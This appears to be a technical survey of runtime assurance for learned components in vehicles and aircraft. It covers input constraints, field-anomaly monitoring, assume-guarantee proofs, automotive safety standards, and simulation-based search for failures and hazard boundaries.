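# Runtime assurance for learned vehicle components: checking field anomalies against the assumptions behind simulation

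## How the assurance loop works

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it operates and keeping a safe response ready in case a check fails. Engineers use it in aircraft, spacecraft, robots and road vehicles that contain learned components. A learned component is a part of the vehicle's software trained on data, such as an object detector or a program that predicts how other road users will move. Developers test these components mostly in simulation, which covers only the inputs that somebody thought to model. In the assurance loop, developers learn what else the vehicles meet on the road, check it against the assumptions behind the simulation, and then change the simulation, the vehicle or both.

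### Why testing a pedestrian detector never ends

An engineer can state what a neural network should output when it detects pedestrians in camera images so that a car can brake for them. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind BMW's first system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver watching the road. One of its examples is a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres, with a longitudinal error of at most 1 metre. Werling and colleagues write that no current perception system meets such a requirement with certainty. Intensive testing always finds violations, and improving the detector cannot rule out a new combination of conditions in which it fails.

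The input side is harder still. Nobody has defined a pedestrian in pixel values in a way that covers both a child in a costume and a man bent double over a pram. Engineers train a network because they lack such a definition, so they also have no complete description to check the network against. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers cannot completely specify or analyse such systems at the level of the model. They propose writing down the conditions under which each component should work.

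Exhaustive testing is impractical because ten conditions with ten values each already give ten billion combinations. A good score on held-back test images is not sufficient assurance either. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) point out in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that relying on such a score assumes most future data will resemble the data already in hand. Developers also cannot simply drive until they have enough statistical evidence. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the usual calculation of the required test distance gives infeasible results at higher levels of automation.

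Developers reduce the testing burden by analysing components separately. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar that brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Estimating each failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2) gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the whole system as a black box would take about 100,000 faultless stops to support the same estimate.

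The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If fog blinds two of them together in one encounter out of 10,000, that alone adds 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability, about nine times the original estimate. A sample of 1,000 encounters would still have about a 90% chance of containing no such case. Exposing the error takes far more driving, which is a good reason to keep checking assumptions after the car goes on sale.

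### The loop, step by step

The developer first states input constraints, which are limits on the inputs or conditions for which the simulation results are supposed to hold. For the pedestrian detector, these might be a vehicle speed of up to 50 km/h, rain of up to 10 mm per hour and people who cross at up to 2 metres per second. (These numbers, and those in the scooter example below, are illustrative.) Zheng and colleagues recommend writing such limits as a contract that pairs assumptions about weather, sensor quality and delay with properties of the component's output.

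The developer simulates use cases within the constraints. A use case is a driving task in a class of situations, such as braking for someone who crosses from behind a parked car. A scenario is one concrete instance in which every parameter has a value. In one scenario, the car travels at 40 km/h on a dry road and a person steps out at 2 m/s, 3 metres to the side of the car's path. The person needs 1.5 seconds to reach the path, and the car covers 16.7 metres in that time. Full braking at 8 m/s² takes 7.7 metres, which leaves about 0.8 seconds for the detector to respond and the brakes to engage, and the simulated car stops in time.

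The vehicle then goes into service with monitors, programs that check during driving whether an assumption or a safety condition holds. One monitor may compare the measured rainfall with the 10 mm limit. Another may perform out-of-distribution detection, which estimates whether an input differs from the data on which the developer trained the component. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a demonstrator of this kind for pedestrian emergency braking. When its radar detects an imminent collision, a neural network classifies the object, and a "safety cage" rejects images that differ from the training data. Because the cage is meant to prevent needless braking, the system may not brake for a person of unusual appearance, who then depends on the driver. A car without an attentive driver would have to slow down when the cage rejected an image.

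An anomaly is a recorded input outside the constraints, or recorded behaviour that the simulation did not predict. Suppose a rider on an electric scooter comes out from behind a parked van at 5 m/s. The detector finds the rider at once and the car brakes fully. But the rider reaches the car's path in 0.6 seconds. A car at 40 km/h would cover 6.7 metres in that time, which is less than its braking distance. The rider gets across with centimetres to spare, and the hard braking triggers a recording.

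The developer compares the record with the constraints to decide whether to extend the simulation or look for an error in it. A crossing speed of 5 m/s exceeds the stated limit of 2 m/s, so the simulation's results don't apply, and the task is widening, which means extending the range of inputs that the simulation covers. If the person had crossed at 1.5 m/s and the car had still failed to stop, the record would contradict the simulation within its limits. The developer would then have to look for an error in the simulation, perhaps a road surface with too much grip, before trusting its other results. The comparison also requires a record, and if the detector misses the person altogether, the car may store nothing unless another sensor or an impact triggers the recording.

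Once the corrected simulation reproduces the event, the developer chooses a remedy:

- retraining, which changes the learned component itself by means of new data;
- a patch, which is a targeted change to software, rules or maps that leaves the learned component as it was;
- a fallback, which is a switch to a simpler or more restricted mode, for instance a backup controller, a safe stop or withdrawal from certain roads or weather.

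Retraining would not help in the scooter case, because the detector worked. A rule that lowers the car's speed beside parked vans addresses the cause. At 20 km/h, the car has 3.3 metres to stop and needs 1.9 metres of that to brake. This leaves a quarter of a second to respond, so the developer may well want an even lower speed.

Werling and colleagues give a similar example with simplified numbers. They simulated road users intruding into the car's lane and estimated an injury rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about ten times the budget for the whole system. The car's own speed was the main factor in the risk, but lowering the maximum speed would have made the function available too rarely. Fleet data showed that the intrusions came from congestion in the adjacent lane, so the remedy was to cap the speed difference between the car and the neighbouring lanes.

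After any such change, the developer verifies again with both the old scenarios and the new one, because an update can cause a regression, a fault in behaviour that was correct before. According to Werling and colleagues, a common regression is that a measure that reduces the risk in one critical scenario increases the risk of false reactions during the rest of the drive.

### Three boundaries

The input constraints are distinct from two other limits, the operational design domain (ODD) and the range of the training data. The ODD is the set of conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, in which the developer designs and permits the automated driving system to operate. The range of the training data is whatever the training examples happen to contain. A developer chooses the ODD and the simulated range and can look both up, but doesn't choose the limits of the training data in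 the same way. For example, a million images may include plenty of rain and plenty of scooters but hardly any scooters in the rain. Out-of-distribution detection can only estimate where such gaps lie.

The scooter rider shows how the boundaries come apart.

| Boundary | What it delimits | Rider crossing at 5 m/s on a dry city street |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Where and when the system may drive | Inside: the street, speed and weather all qualify |
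| Simulated range | Inputs for which the developer claims simulation results | Outside: the limit is 2 m/s |
| Training data | Inputs similar to the examples used in training | Inside: the data contain many scooter riders |

Detecting this anomaly requires checking the crossing speed against the input constraints. A monitor that checks only for departure from the ODD would raise no alarm, and neither would a good out-of-distribution detector. Extending the simulated crossing speeds to 5 m/s would not change the ODD, so the car would not be permitted to drive in any new conditions.

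Simulation may also cover conditions outside the ODD. For example, a developer may simulate dense fog that the ODD excludes, to find out what happens if fog rolls in halfway through a journey. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the hazard analysis in the main automotive standard on this subject explicitly extends beyond the ODD. A very small ODD makes assurance easier. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* limits its demonstrator to ideal conditions, with a top speed of 70 km/h and no surrounding traffic, to make it possible to complete a safety case.

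### Aircraft control and automotive standards

The fast part of the loop, which checks the machine during operation and has a response ready, comes from aviation and control engineering. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a filter between the machine and a primary controller that has not been fully verified. A monitor observes the machine's state and the proposed command, and a backup controller replaces or modifies the command when safety requires it. The primary controller can be a person, as it was in May 2016 when a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

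The ground-collision system needed no model of the pilot, which makes the design attractive for neural networks. Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup without understanding how the primary controller works, and they need not repeat the verification whenever the controller changes. The design only partly carries over to cars. An aircraft's instruments measure its altitude and speed independently of the pilot, but in a car, the pedestrian detector supplies part of the state that a monitor needs. If the detector misses a person, a monitor that relies on its output will not detect the error. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that safety guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it.

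Field monitoring, the slower part of the loop, looks for such deviations. The car industry has written it into ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of the intended functionality. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) defines that safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can cause harm even when nothing has broken. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in electrical and electronic systems. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency-braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. ISO calls the circumstance that leads to such a mistake a "triggering condition".

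The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as reducing the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Recording an anomaly can make an unknown scenario known, and only then can the developer simulate it. Clause 13, added in 2022, covers the operation phase. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this includes checking the accuracy of the risk estimate made at release. Werling and colleagues write that the estimate can be wrong if developers overlook a hazard or assume the wrong conditions, or if traffic changes over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves.

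ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) remains the current edition, although ISO has marked it for revision. On 3 July 2026, ISO was still studying a working draft of the second edition.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) supplements both older standards for AI components. It adapts them and adds a causal model of errors in AI systems, a reference life cycle, a method for deriving safety requirements, and guidance on data. Several of its headings match steps of the loop. One covers refining the definition of the input space, and the clause on operation covers the steps from field data collection to retraining, revalidation and renewed approval. The document does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk, which ISO considers impossible given the range of applications and the pace of change. Each developer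 therefore has to argue that the risk of its own product is acceptable.

Werling and colleagues object that the supplement assumes developers have already derived performance targets for the AI component from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. They argue that existing standards do not explain how to derive these targets for systems that let the driver look away. ISO marked the supplement for revision too, on 10 February 2026. A newer specification, ISO/TS 5083:2025, covers automated driving in which the system, rather than the driver, monitors the road. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes operational monitoring and field updates among its life-cycle stages.

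### Kinds of evidence

The kinds of evidence for the loop differ greatly in strength. A mathematical proof can establish that a controller keeps a vehicle out of danger in every state that a model allows, but the proof doesn't hold where the model is wrong. Simulation experiments can show how behaviour varies within the constraints, though Betschinske and colleagues found no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads. Tests of monitors measure how often the software flags unusual inputs, but researchers usually choose those inputs, and real traffic may produce subtler ones. Fleet data come from real traffic but contain only what the vehicles recorded, and often only what a company chose to publish. For example, Werling and colleagues report that BMW's system operates within expected norms, but their account of the monitoring gives no counts. An engineering demonstration can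 prove that the steps work together in one system, which falls well short of proving that they make a fleet safer. Recall filings document what a company changed after a failure on the road and omit failures that nobody noticed.

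## What proofs guarantee, and under which assumptions

A proof about a vehicle shows that if the environment satisfies an assumption A, the system satisfies a property P. Engineers call this assume-guarantee reasoning. For the car in the scooter example, A might be that nobody crosses faster than 2 m/s, and P that the car stops before it reaches anyone who is crossing. The proof then does not cover the scooter rider, who crosses faster than that.

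The method also lets engineers verify a system in parts. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the simplest rule of this kind. Suppose one part, M₁, satisfies property P whenever the other part, M₂, satisfies assumption A. If M₂ does satisfy A, the two parts together satisfy P. When M₂ consists of a camera and a neural network, they consider it infeasible to prove that it satisfies A, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the weather precisely. They propose checking A while the machine operates.

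### The weakest assumption that suffices

Any proof becomes easy if the developer assumes enough. A car can be proved safe by assuming that nobody ever crosses the street, but that assumption would fail within minutes. Developers therefore look for the weakest assumption that still suffices, which excludes no environment where the system would be safe. Formally, A is the weakest assumption for a system M and a property P if, for every environment N, M satisfies P in N exactly when N satisfies A.

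The crossing example shows the difference between a sufficient assumption and the weakest sufficient one. Suppose the detector and brakes together take 0.5 seconds to respond (an invented figure). At 40 km/h, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time and another 7.7 metres while braking, for a total of 13.3 metres. In the worst case, the car and the person are on course to reach the same point at the same moment. The car can then stop in time only if the person is at least 1.2 seconds from its path, because the car would cover 13.3 metres in that time without braking. Someone who starts 3 metres to the side can therefore cross at up to 2.5 m/s. The limit of 2 m/s is sufficient but stricter than necessary, so the car would record a jogger at 2.3 m/s as an anomaly even though it could have stopped.

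The weakest assumption may involve quantities that the car can't measure. The calculation above depends on the road's grip, which a car usually can't measure until it brakes hard. If A includes a condition on grip, A can fail without the car detecting it, and the car will keep driving even though the guarantee no longer applies. A developer may prefer a stronger assumption that the car's sensors can check, such as a dry road well above freezing.

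Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, made this trade-off part of a general proposal. They want engineers to extract, preferably during design, assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the specification to hold, and the system to monitor them as it runs. The assumptions should ideally be as weak as possible, but also efficient to monitor and, if there is a human operator, easy to explain. Seshia and colleagues accept that engineers may therefore have to settle for stronger assumptions. Their example is a vehicle that has to keep a minimum distance from every object. It can measure the distance directly, but it also tracks traffic lights, the speeds of nearby vehicles and estimates of what their drivers intend. The assumption would be a condition on all of these that ensures the vehicle keeps its distance. In 2017 they had extracted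 such assumptions only in simple cases.

### An assumption on a neural network's outputs

Păsăreanu and colleagues derive the assumption by analysing everything except the network. Their case study is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A controller then steers left, right or straight on. The industrial partner supplied two safety properties: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and must never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

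The analysis needs a finite model, so they divide the position into three bands (left, centre and right) and the heading into three as well. They then proceed as follows:

1. They check the controller and the aircraft's motion on the supposition that the network is always right. This exposes design errors unrelated to perception, and they found none.
2. They let the network output anything at all, and mark every state in which the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far.
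3. They work backwards from these errors. If the aircraft's motion leads from some state to an error and no network output could prevent it, that state counts as an error too.
4. They merge the states that a monitor could not tell apart. A merged state counts as an error if any of its members does.
5. They delete the errors. The sequences of network outputs that remain permissible make up the assumption.

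Which assumption is weakest depends on the quantities it may include. An assumption about both the network's outputs and the aircraft's true position would be more permissive, but the aircraft could not check it, because it relies on the network to estimate its position. An assumption about the outputs alone has to be stricter, and for some systems none exists. TaxiNet has a small one, with 7 states when the network has nine possible outputs, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and the aircraft. With 303 possible outputs, the assumption has 301 states, and a laptop computed it in 82 seconds.

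The more permissive version is still useful for testing, where engineers know the true position, because it shows which of the network's mistakes matter. For example, if the aircraft is in the right-hand band and points well to the right, this version allows the network to wrongly place it in the centre or wrongly output a roughly straight heading, but not both. The industrial partner uses such conditions to work out requirements for the network.

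Păsăreanu and colleagues also estimated how often the network would break the output-only assumption by running it on 11,108 images and counting how often it confused one band with another. In their published model, the network places a centred aircraft correctly 96.2% of the time, but an aircraft in the left-hand band only 31.9% of the time and one in the right-hand band 60.2%. Using a probabilistic model checker, which computes the chances of reaching each state, they confirmed that the monitored aircraft never violates either safety property. However, the probability that the monitor aborts the run approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The model ends at an abort, so the result doesn't establish that a real aircraft could stop safely at that point.

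The guarantee also depends heavily on the model of the aircraft's motion. In that model, an aircraft that starts in the centre and always receives the command to go straight stays in the centre. If the camera image froze and the network output "centred and aligned" on every frame, the outputs would satisfy the assumption. But on a real taxiway, a crosswind or a slight bend could carry the aircraft over the edge without the monitor raising an alarm.

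### Learning input conditions from tests

Many components work with continuous signals and arithmetic that a few bands cannot represent. The tool EPIcuRus handles components written in Simulink, a language for modeling control systems. It looks for conditions on a component's inputs under which the component meets a requirement. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues, 2021) extends the tool.

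The tool first uses a model checker to determine whether the component meets the requirement for all inputs or for none, since in either case there is no condition to find. Otherwise, it generates test inputs, simulates the component on each and labels the result as a pass or a failure. A learning algorithm then proposes a condition that separates the passes from the failures, and the model checker searches exhaustively for an input that satisfies the condition but violates the requirement. If the search finishes without finding one, the condition is sound. If the check fails or gives no verdict, the tool generates tests again. Using simulation to label the tests saves time, because for the satellite component described below one simulation takes 0.9 seconds and one model check takes about 21.

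The learning algorithm is genetic programming, which creates new formulas from existing ones and keeps those with the best scores. Let s be the share of tests satisfying a candidate condition that pass, and i the share of all tests that satisfy the condition. The score is s if s is below 1, and 1 + i if s equals 1. Permissiveness therefore raises the score only when every test that satisfies the condition passes.

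Passing every test is weaker evidence than a proof. For a controller of two water tanks, one input is safe below 0.58 and from 2 upwards. In one run, the genetic search produced a condition that allowed values up to 0.5855 or from 2.0065 upwards. This condition is unsound because it allows unsafe values from 0.58 to 0.5855, a narrow range that a suite of 300 tests can easily miss.

Gaaloul and colleagues started with 94 requirements for 12 models, 11 of them from a Lockheed Martin benchmark. The model checker could not handle 27, proved 47 without any assumption and refuted one, which left 19. They tested these with input signals of different shapes, for a total of 32 combinations, and ran each combination 100 times. Genetic programming found a sound assumption at least once for 31 combinations, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search. In a single run, though, all three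 methods succeeded slightly less than half the time. Genetic programming's advantage was that its assumptions admitted more of the sampled inputs, on average about 50 out of 100, compared with 30 for decision trees and 42 for random search.

The twelfth model was the attitude control of ESAIL, a small satellite for maritime services. One requirement is that the controller command almost no torque about one axis when the satellite already points almost exactly where it should. The engineers' own assumption for this requirement combines ten terms in the satellite's rotation speeds and the momentum of its reaction wheels, and the model checker could neither prove nor refute that it was sufficient. When Gaaloul and colleagues used EPIcuRus to look for permissive assumptions, the two most influential terms turned up in 59 to 88 of 100 runs, but the checker could not confirm any of the results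 either. When they restricted it to simpler formulas, 16 of 100 runs produced a sound assumption, taking about six hours each. These assumptions amount to little more than "the satellite is turning slowly about two of its axes". The engineers still found them useful, and writing down the full assumption uncovered errors in the satellite's design documents.

The developer has to choose between a permissive assumption without a proof and a proven one that excludes many harmless inputs. The proof applies only to a modified model of one component. The checker could not load the model of the whole satellite, and it could load the attitude controller's model only after engineers replaced 19 blocks by hand. EPIcuRus also counts a condition as sound even if the checker rules out violations only up to some time limit.

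### What published guarantees take for granted

Proofs in the research literature rest mostly on assumptions about models. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. In their account, a guarantee that a model satisfies also holds for the real system if the assumptions hold for that model paired with the real system in its real environment. Without those assumptions, the proof applies only to the model.

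Li and colleagues labelled each assumption by its subject, using more than one label where necessary. Modelling assumptions, which cover the choice of mathematical description and the claim that it matches the machine, accounted for 53.8% of the labels. Sensing and perception together accounted for only 8.5%, and perception was rarer among safety guarantees than among guarantees about feasibility or performance. Papers seldom stated any assumption about the neural network itself. Many safety guarantees held only from certain starting states. As an example of good practice, Li and colleagues cite a proof that states how many measurements may go missing in any window of a given length.

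This distribution is worrying for a car with a learned pedestrian detector, since the assumption most likely to fail is the one authors are least likely to state. But the percentages are rough. The three researchers assigned the labels by hand and concede that they may have put some assumptions about sensing under the broad label for abstraction. They also note that authors may omit assumptions for lack of space, and that engineers of deployed systems may be more careful.

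### A bound on harm

The probability of harm splits into parts according to whether A holds and whether the monitor notices when it doesn't. Consider one hour of driving. Let H be the event that the car causes harm, let A now stand for the event that the assumption holds throughout the hour, and let D be the event that the monitor detects every breach. Then

Pr(H) = Pr(H and A) + Pr(H and not A and not D) + Pr(H and not A and D).

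Nobody knows how a car behaves when an assumption has failed unnoticed, so the cautious course is to count every such hour as harmful. This can only increase the middle term, and the equation becomes a bound:

Pr(H) ≤ Pr(H and A) + Pr(not A and not D) + Pr(H and not A and D).

The following table works through the bound with invented numbers.

| Term | Invented figures | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|
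| Harm while A holds | Once in 10 million hours | 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A broken without detection | A fails in one hour in 1,000, and the monitor misses 5% of these cases | 50 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A broken and detected, but harm follows | The monitor detects the other 95%, and harm follows in 1% of them | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sum | | 59.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

A proof that A guarantees P can remove only the first term, which here would lower the bound from 59.6 to 59.5 in a million. Widening A would lower it much further. If a broader A failed in only one hour in 10,000, the other two terms would shrink to a tenth of their size and the bound would fall to about 6 in a million, provided the car copes with the added conditions. If it doesn't, the first term rises. A better monitor reduces the middle term, and a later section covers detection rates. The last term depends on what the car does after an alarm, and a proof about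 a backup controller would have its own assumptions.

The bound may be far too pessimistic, because breaking an assumption doesn't always lead to harm. The scooter rider, for example, broke the assumption about crossing speed and got across unhurt. If only one undetected breach in 200 led to harm, the middle term's actual contribution would be 0.25 in a million, and the response to alarms would matter most.

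The proof removes the first term only if the model of the vehicle is right. Suppose rain within the permitted 10 mm per hour makes the road slippery, so the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of the 8 m/s² assumed in the model. From 40 km/h it needs 17.9 metres to stop, including the distance it travels during the half-second response. A person crossing at 2 m/s, the highest speed the constraints allow, leaves it only 16.7 metres, so the car fails to stop in time even though every stated constraint holds.

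In *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016) used a model checker to verify that a delivery robot would never drive into an obstacle, provided that no obstacle moved faster than an assumed maximum speed. They set this maximum to 0.2 m/s and added a monitor that made the robot brake when it observed anything faster within a certain radius. They then simulated the robot with different obstacle speeds and radii and counted collisions. Some collisions happened even though every obstacle kept to the limit, because the radius was too small for the robot to brake in time. The speed assumption alone was therefore not sufficient for the simulated robot. Other collisions happened with a large radius because the obstacles were so fast that braking no longer helped, so detecting a broken assumption did not always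 prevent a collision. With a suitable radius, the robot also avoided collisions with some obstacles that exceeded the limit, so a broken assumption need not lead to harm.

### Can anyone write down the assumptions for a street?

Seshia and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to the whole approach. For a car in rush-hour traffic, they write, it may be impossible even to define all the variables that matter, let alone every way they could behave. If an engineer lets the modelled environment do anything, somebody can always step out half a metre in front of the bumper, and the verifier reports so many unrealistic failures that its results are useless. An assumption strong enough to exclude these cases has to describe how people behave in streets, and no such description is complete.

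Păsăreanu and colleagues avoid this by placing the assumption at the component's interface. Their assumption for TaxiNet restricts only the numbers that pass from the network to the controller, not rain, glare or the camera. A computer can list every permitted sequence of these numbers. The monitor reads them directly, so in principle it cannot miss a breach, and the middle term of the bound disappears. The remaining risks are that the model of the aircraft is wrong and that an abort comes too late.

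The reply works for the taxiway because the aircraft's position changes predictably. Starting from a known position, the model determines where the aircraft can be next, which restricts the safe outputs. But a pedestrian can appear at almost any moment, and a monitor that reads only the detector's output cannot detect that one was missed. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that an output-only assumption may not exist, and they suggest that other sensors could sometimes supply the true state. In a car, a radar might check the camera, but the middle term then returns because it depends on how often the radar misses the same pedestrian as the camera.

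Interface assumptions suit the parts of a car that receive measured quantities, such as a brake controller that takes speed and distance as inputs. For the street, developers can write down constraints such as a limit on crossing speed, but they can't know that the list is complete. Seshia and colleagues accept this and recommend that engineers keep gathering data from real and simulated environments to update their models.

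## What simulation shows about behaviour inside the constraints

Developers can prove little about a whole car with a learned pedestrian detector, so they run its software in a simulator, one scenario at a time, and infer how the car behaves across the rest of the permitted range. What they can infer depends on how they chose the scenarios and how closely the simulator matches the road.

### From a use case to scenarios

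A developer turns a use case into scenarios by choosing parameters, giving each a range and stating how often each value occurs. For a person who crosses from behind a parked car, the result might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Parameter | Range | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 20 to 50 km/h | All speeds equally likely |
| Crossing speed | 0.5 to 2 m/s | Mostly between 1.2 and 1.6 m/s |
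| Starting distance to the side | 1 to 5 m | All distances equally likely |
| Rain | 0 to 10 mm per hour | None in 90% of scenarios |

The ranges are input constraints. The last column adds the operational scenario distribution, a term used in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025). Some parameters have to vary together. If the developer sampled rain and road grip separately, many scenarios would combine a downpour with the grip of a dry road.

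Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, describe VerifAI, an open-source toolkit that automates the work from this point on. Their example is TaxiNet, the network that estimates an aircraft's position from camera images. They treat it as a black box and know nothing about its training images. VerifAI then works as follows:

1. The engineer describes the environment in Scenic, a programming language for probability distributions over physical scenes. The taxiing program is 16 lines long. It sets the time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and makes it rain in a third of cases, but only under three of the six cloud types. The aircraft starts up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and points up to 30 degrees away from it.
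2. A sampler picks one point from this space. The point consists of a few meaningful numbers, such as the time and the amount of rain, rather than the millions of pixels in an image.
3. A flight simulator turns the numbers into camera images and runs the network, the controller and the aircraft together.
4. A monitor checks the run against a requirement, for example that the aircraft must not be more than 2.5 metres off the centreline for more than ten time steps. It can also measure how close a safe run came to a violation.
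5. VerifAI saves the result in a table, and some samplers use the table to choose the next point.

Passive samplers ignore earlier results and either draw points at random or spread them evenly over the space. Active samplers concentrate on areas where earlier runs failed or nearly failed. In earlier work with Boeing, the VerifAI team found failures of TaxiNet this way, traced their causes and retrained the network on synthetic images. Retraining removed several failures and improved overall performance.

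The engineer can also use the table to train a monitor, keeping only quantities that the aircraft can measure reliably in operation, such as the weather and the time of day, and leaving out the network's own output. VerifAI cuts each run into short segments and labels each one by whether the aircraft violates a condition within the next few steps. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule that predicts the label early enough for the aircraft to hand over control to a person or a simpler controller.

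### Searching for failures

If failures are rare, nearly all randomly sampled runs cover scenarios that the car handles well. A search for failures finds more of them with the same computing time, but fixing them may do little for safety. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A search that finds only such rare faults improves safety less than a few random runs that reveal a common one.

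Some researchers now have language models propose the difficult cases. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, ran two models on a laptop. The first model receives a description of the environment, the system and its safety requirements, and writes scenarios in batches of four. The second, from a different developer, criticises each scenario, and the first revises it. Ordinary software then checks the format and sends the scenario to the simulator. If the simulated system succeeds in at most 45 of 50 attempts, collides more than 24 times or reaches less than three quarters of its targets, the first model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it receives a list of recent scenarios and must write one that differs from them.

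Hodge and colleagues tested a simulated robot with a learned controller. The robot had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. They generated 512 scenarios with the language models and 512 with each of two random methods, and ran each scenario 50 times. The robot completed about 80% of its runs in each random set. In the language models' set, it completed fewer runs and collided more often. Two of the three worst scenarios had a dense cluster of obstacles near the robot's starting point. In one of them, the robot hit obstacles 144 times in 50 runs.

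The comparison does not show how much the language models' scenario design contributed to the results, because the models usually chose ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the highest numbers allowed. Both random methods placed one to 20 tiles, and one placed one to ten obstacles while the other placed five to ten. A random method that always placed ten obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison. Some of the generated scenarios contained more than ten obstacles, although the prompts forbade it. Failures in these scenarios are not evidence about behaviour inside the constraints, so the software has to reject such scenarios before the simulation. The obstacles were also stationary, so the simulations did not cover moving obstacles such as pedestrians.

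### Searching for the boundary

A developer needs to know the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, not just a list of failures, to judge how far the car was from danger in scenarios where it didn't fail. A monitor could then raise an alarm as the car approaches that boundary. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called MLCSHE for finding this boundary.

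The method sets the detector's outputs directly instead of testing a particular detector, and searches for combinations of scenario and output that bring the car to the edge of danger. It considers both because the effect of a wrong output depends on the scenario. For example, a detector that mistakes an animal for a pedestrian makes the car stop, which may be harmless. The boundary marked by these combinations remains valid after the developer retrains the detector, provided the rest of the car stays the same.

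The boundary is not a sharp line. Sharifi (2024), in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives two reasons: the simulator moves pedestrians at random, and two nearly identical inputs can lead later parts of the software to act differently. MLCSHE therefore counts a region as unsafe if more than a chosen share of the inputs in it violate the requirement. In the experiment, this share was 10%. The search runs in six steps:

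1. It creates ten random scenarios and ten random sequences of detector outputs. A scenario has seven parameters, including the weather, the time of day and the density of pedestrians. An output sequence describes up to two detected objects with 11 parameters each, such as the label and the position in the image.
2. It combines scenarios with output sequences and simulates each pair. A pair is unsafe if the car comes within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front.
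3. For each pair, it takes all the simulated pairs that resemble it, calculates the unsafe share among them and puts a confidence interval around that share. The pair's score is the distance from 10% to the farther end of the interval, divided by 0.9. A low score means that the pair probably lies close to the boundary.
4. Each scenario and each output sequence receives the best score of any pair that includes it. The search keeps up to three of each as partners for the next round: the best one and some random ones that differ from it.
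5. It breeds new scenarios and new output sequences separately, by recombining good ones and changing them at random, and returns to step 2 until it has used up its budget.
6. From all the simulated pairs, it returns those that lie close enough to the boundary and differ enough from one another.

Breeding the two populations separately splits a problem with 29 parameters into one with seven and one with 22.

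Because the score depends on the confidence interval, a precise result takes many simulations. Suppose 6 of 60 similar pairs are unsafe. The estimate is exactly 10%, but the 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 20.1%, so the score is still 0.11. A score of 0.01 would take more than 4,000 simulations of similar pairs.

Sharifi and colleagues tested the method on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in the simulator CARLA. They compared it with random search and with an ordinary genetic algorithm, which evolves scenario and output together. They ran each method ten times, with 1,300 simulations per run. One simulation took about five minutes, and the whole experiment took more than 1,800 hours. The table gives the average number of distinct pairs that each method found near the boundary, for four definitions of "near".

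| Highest score that counts as near | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.20 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |

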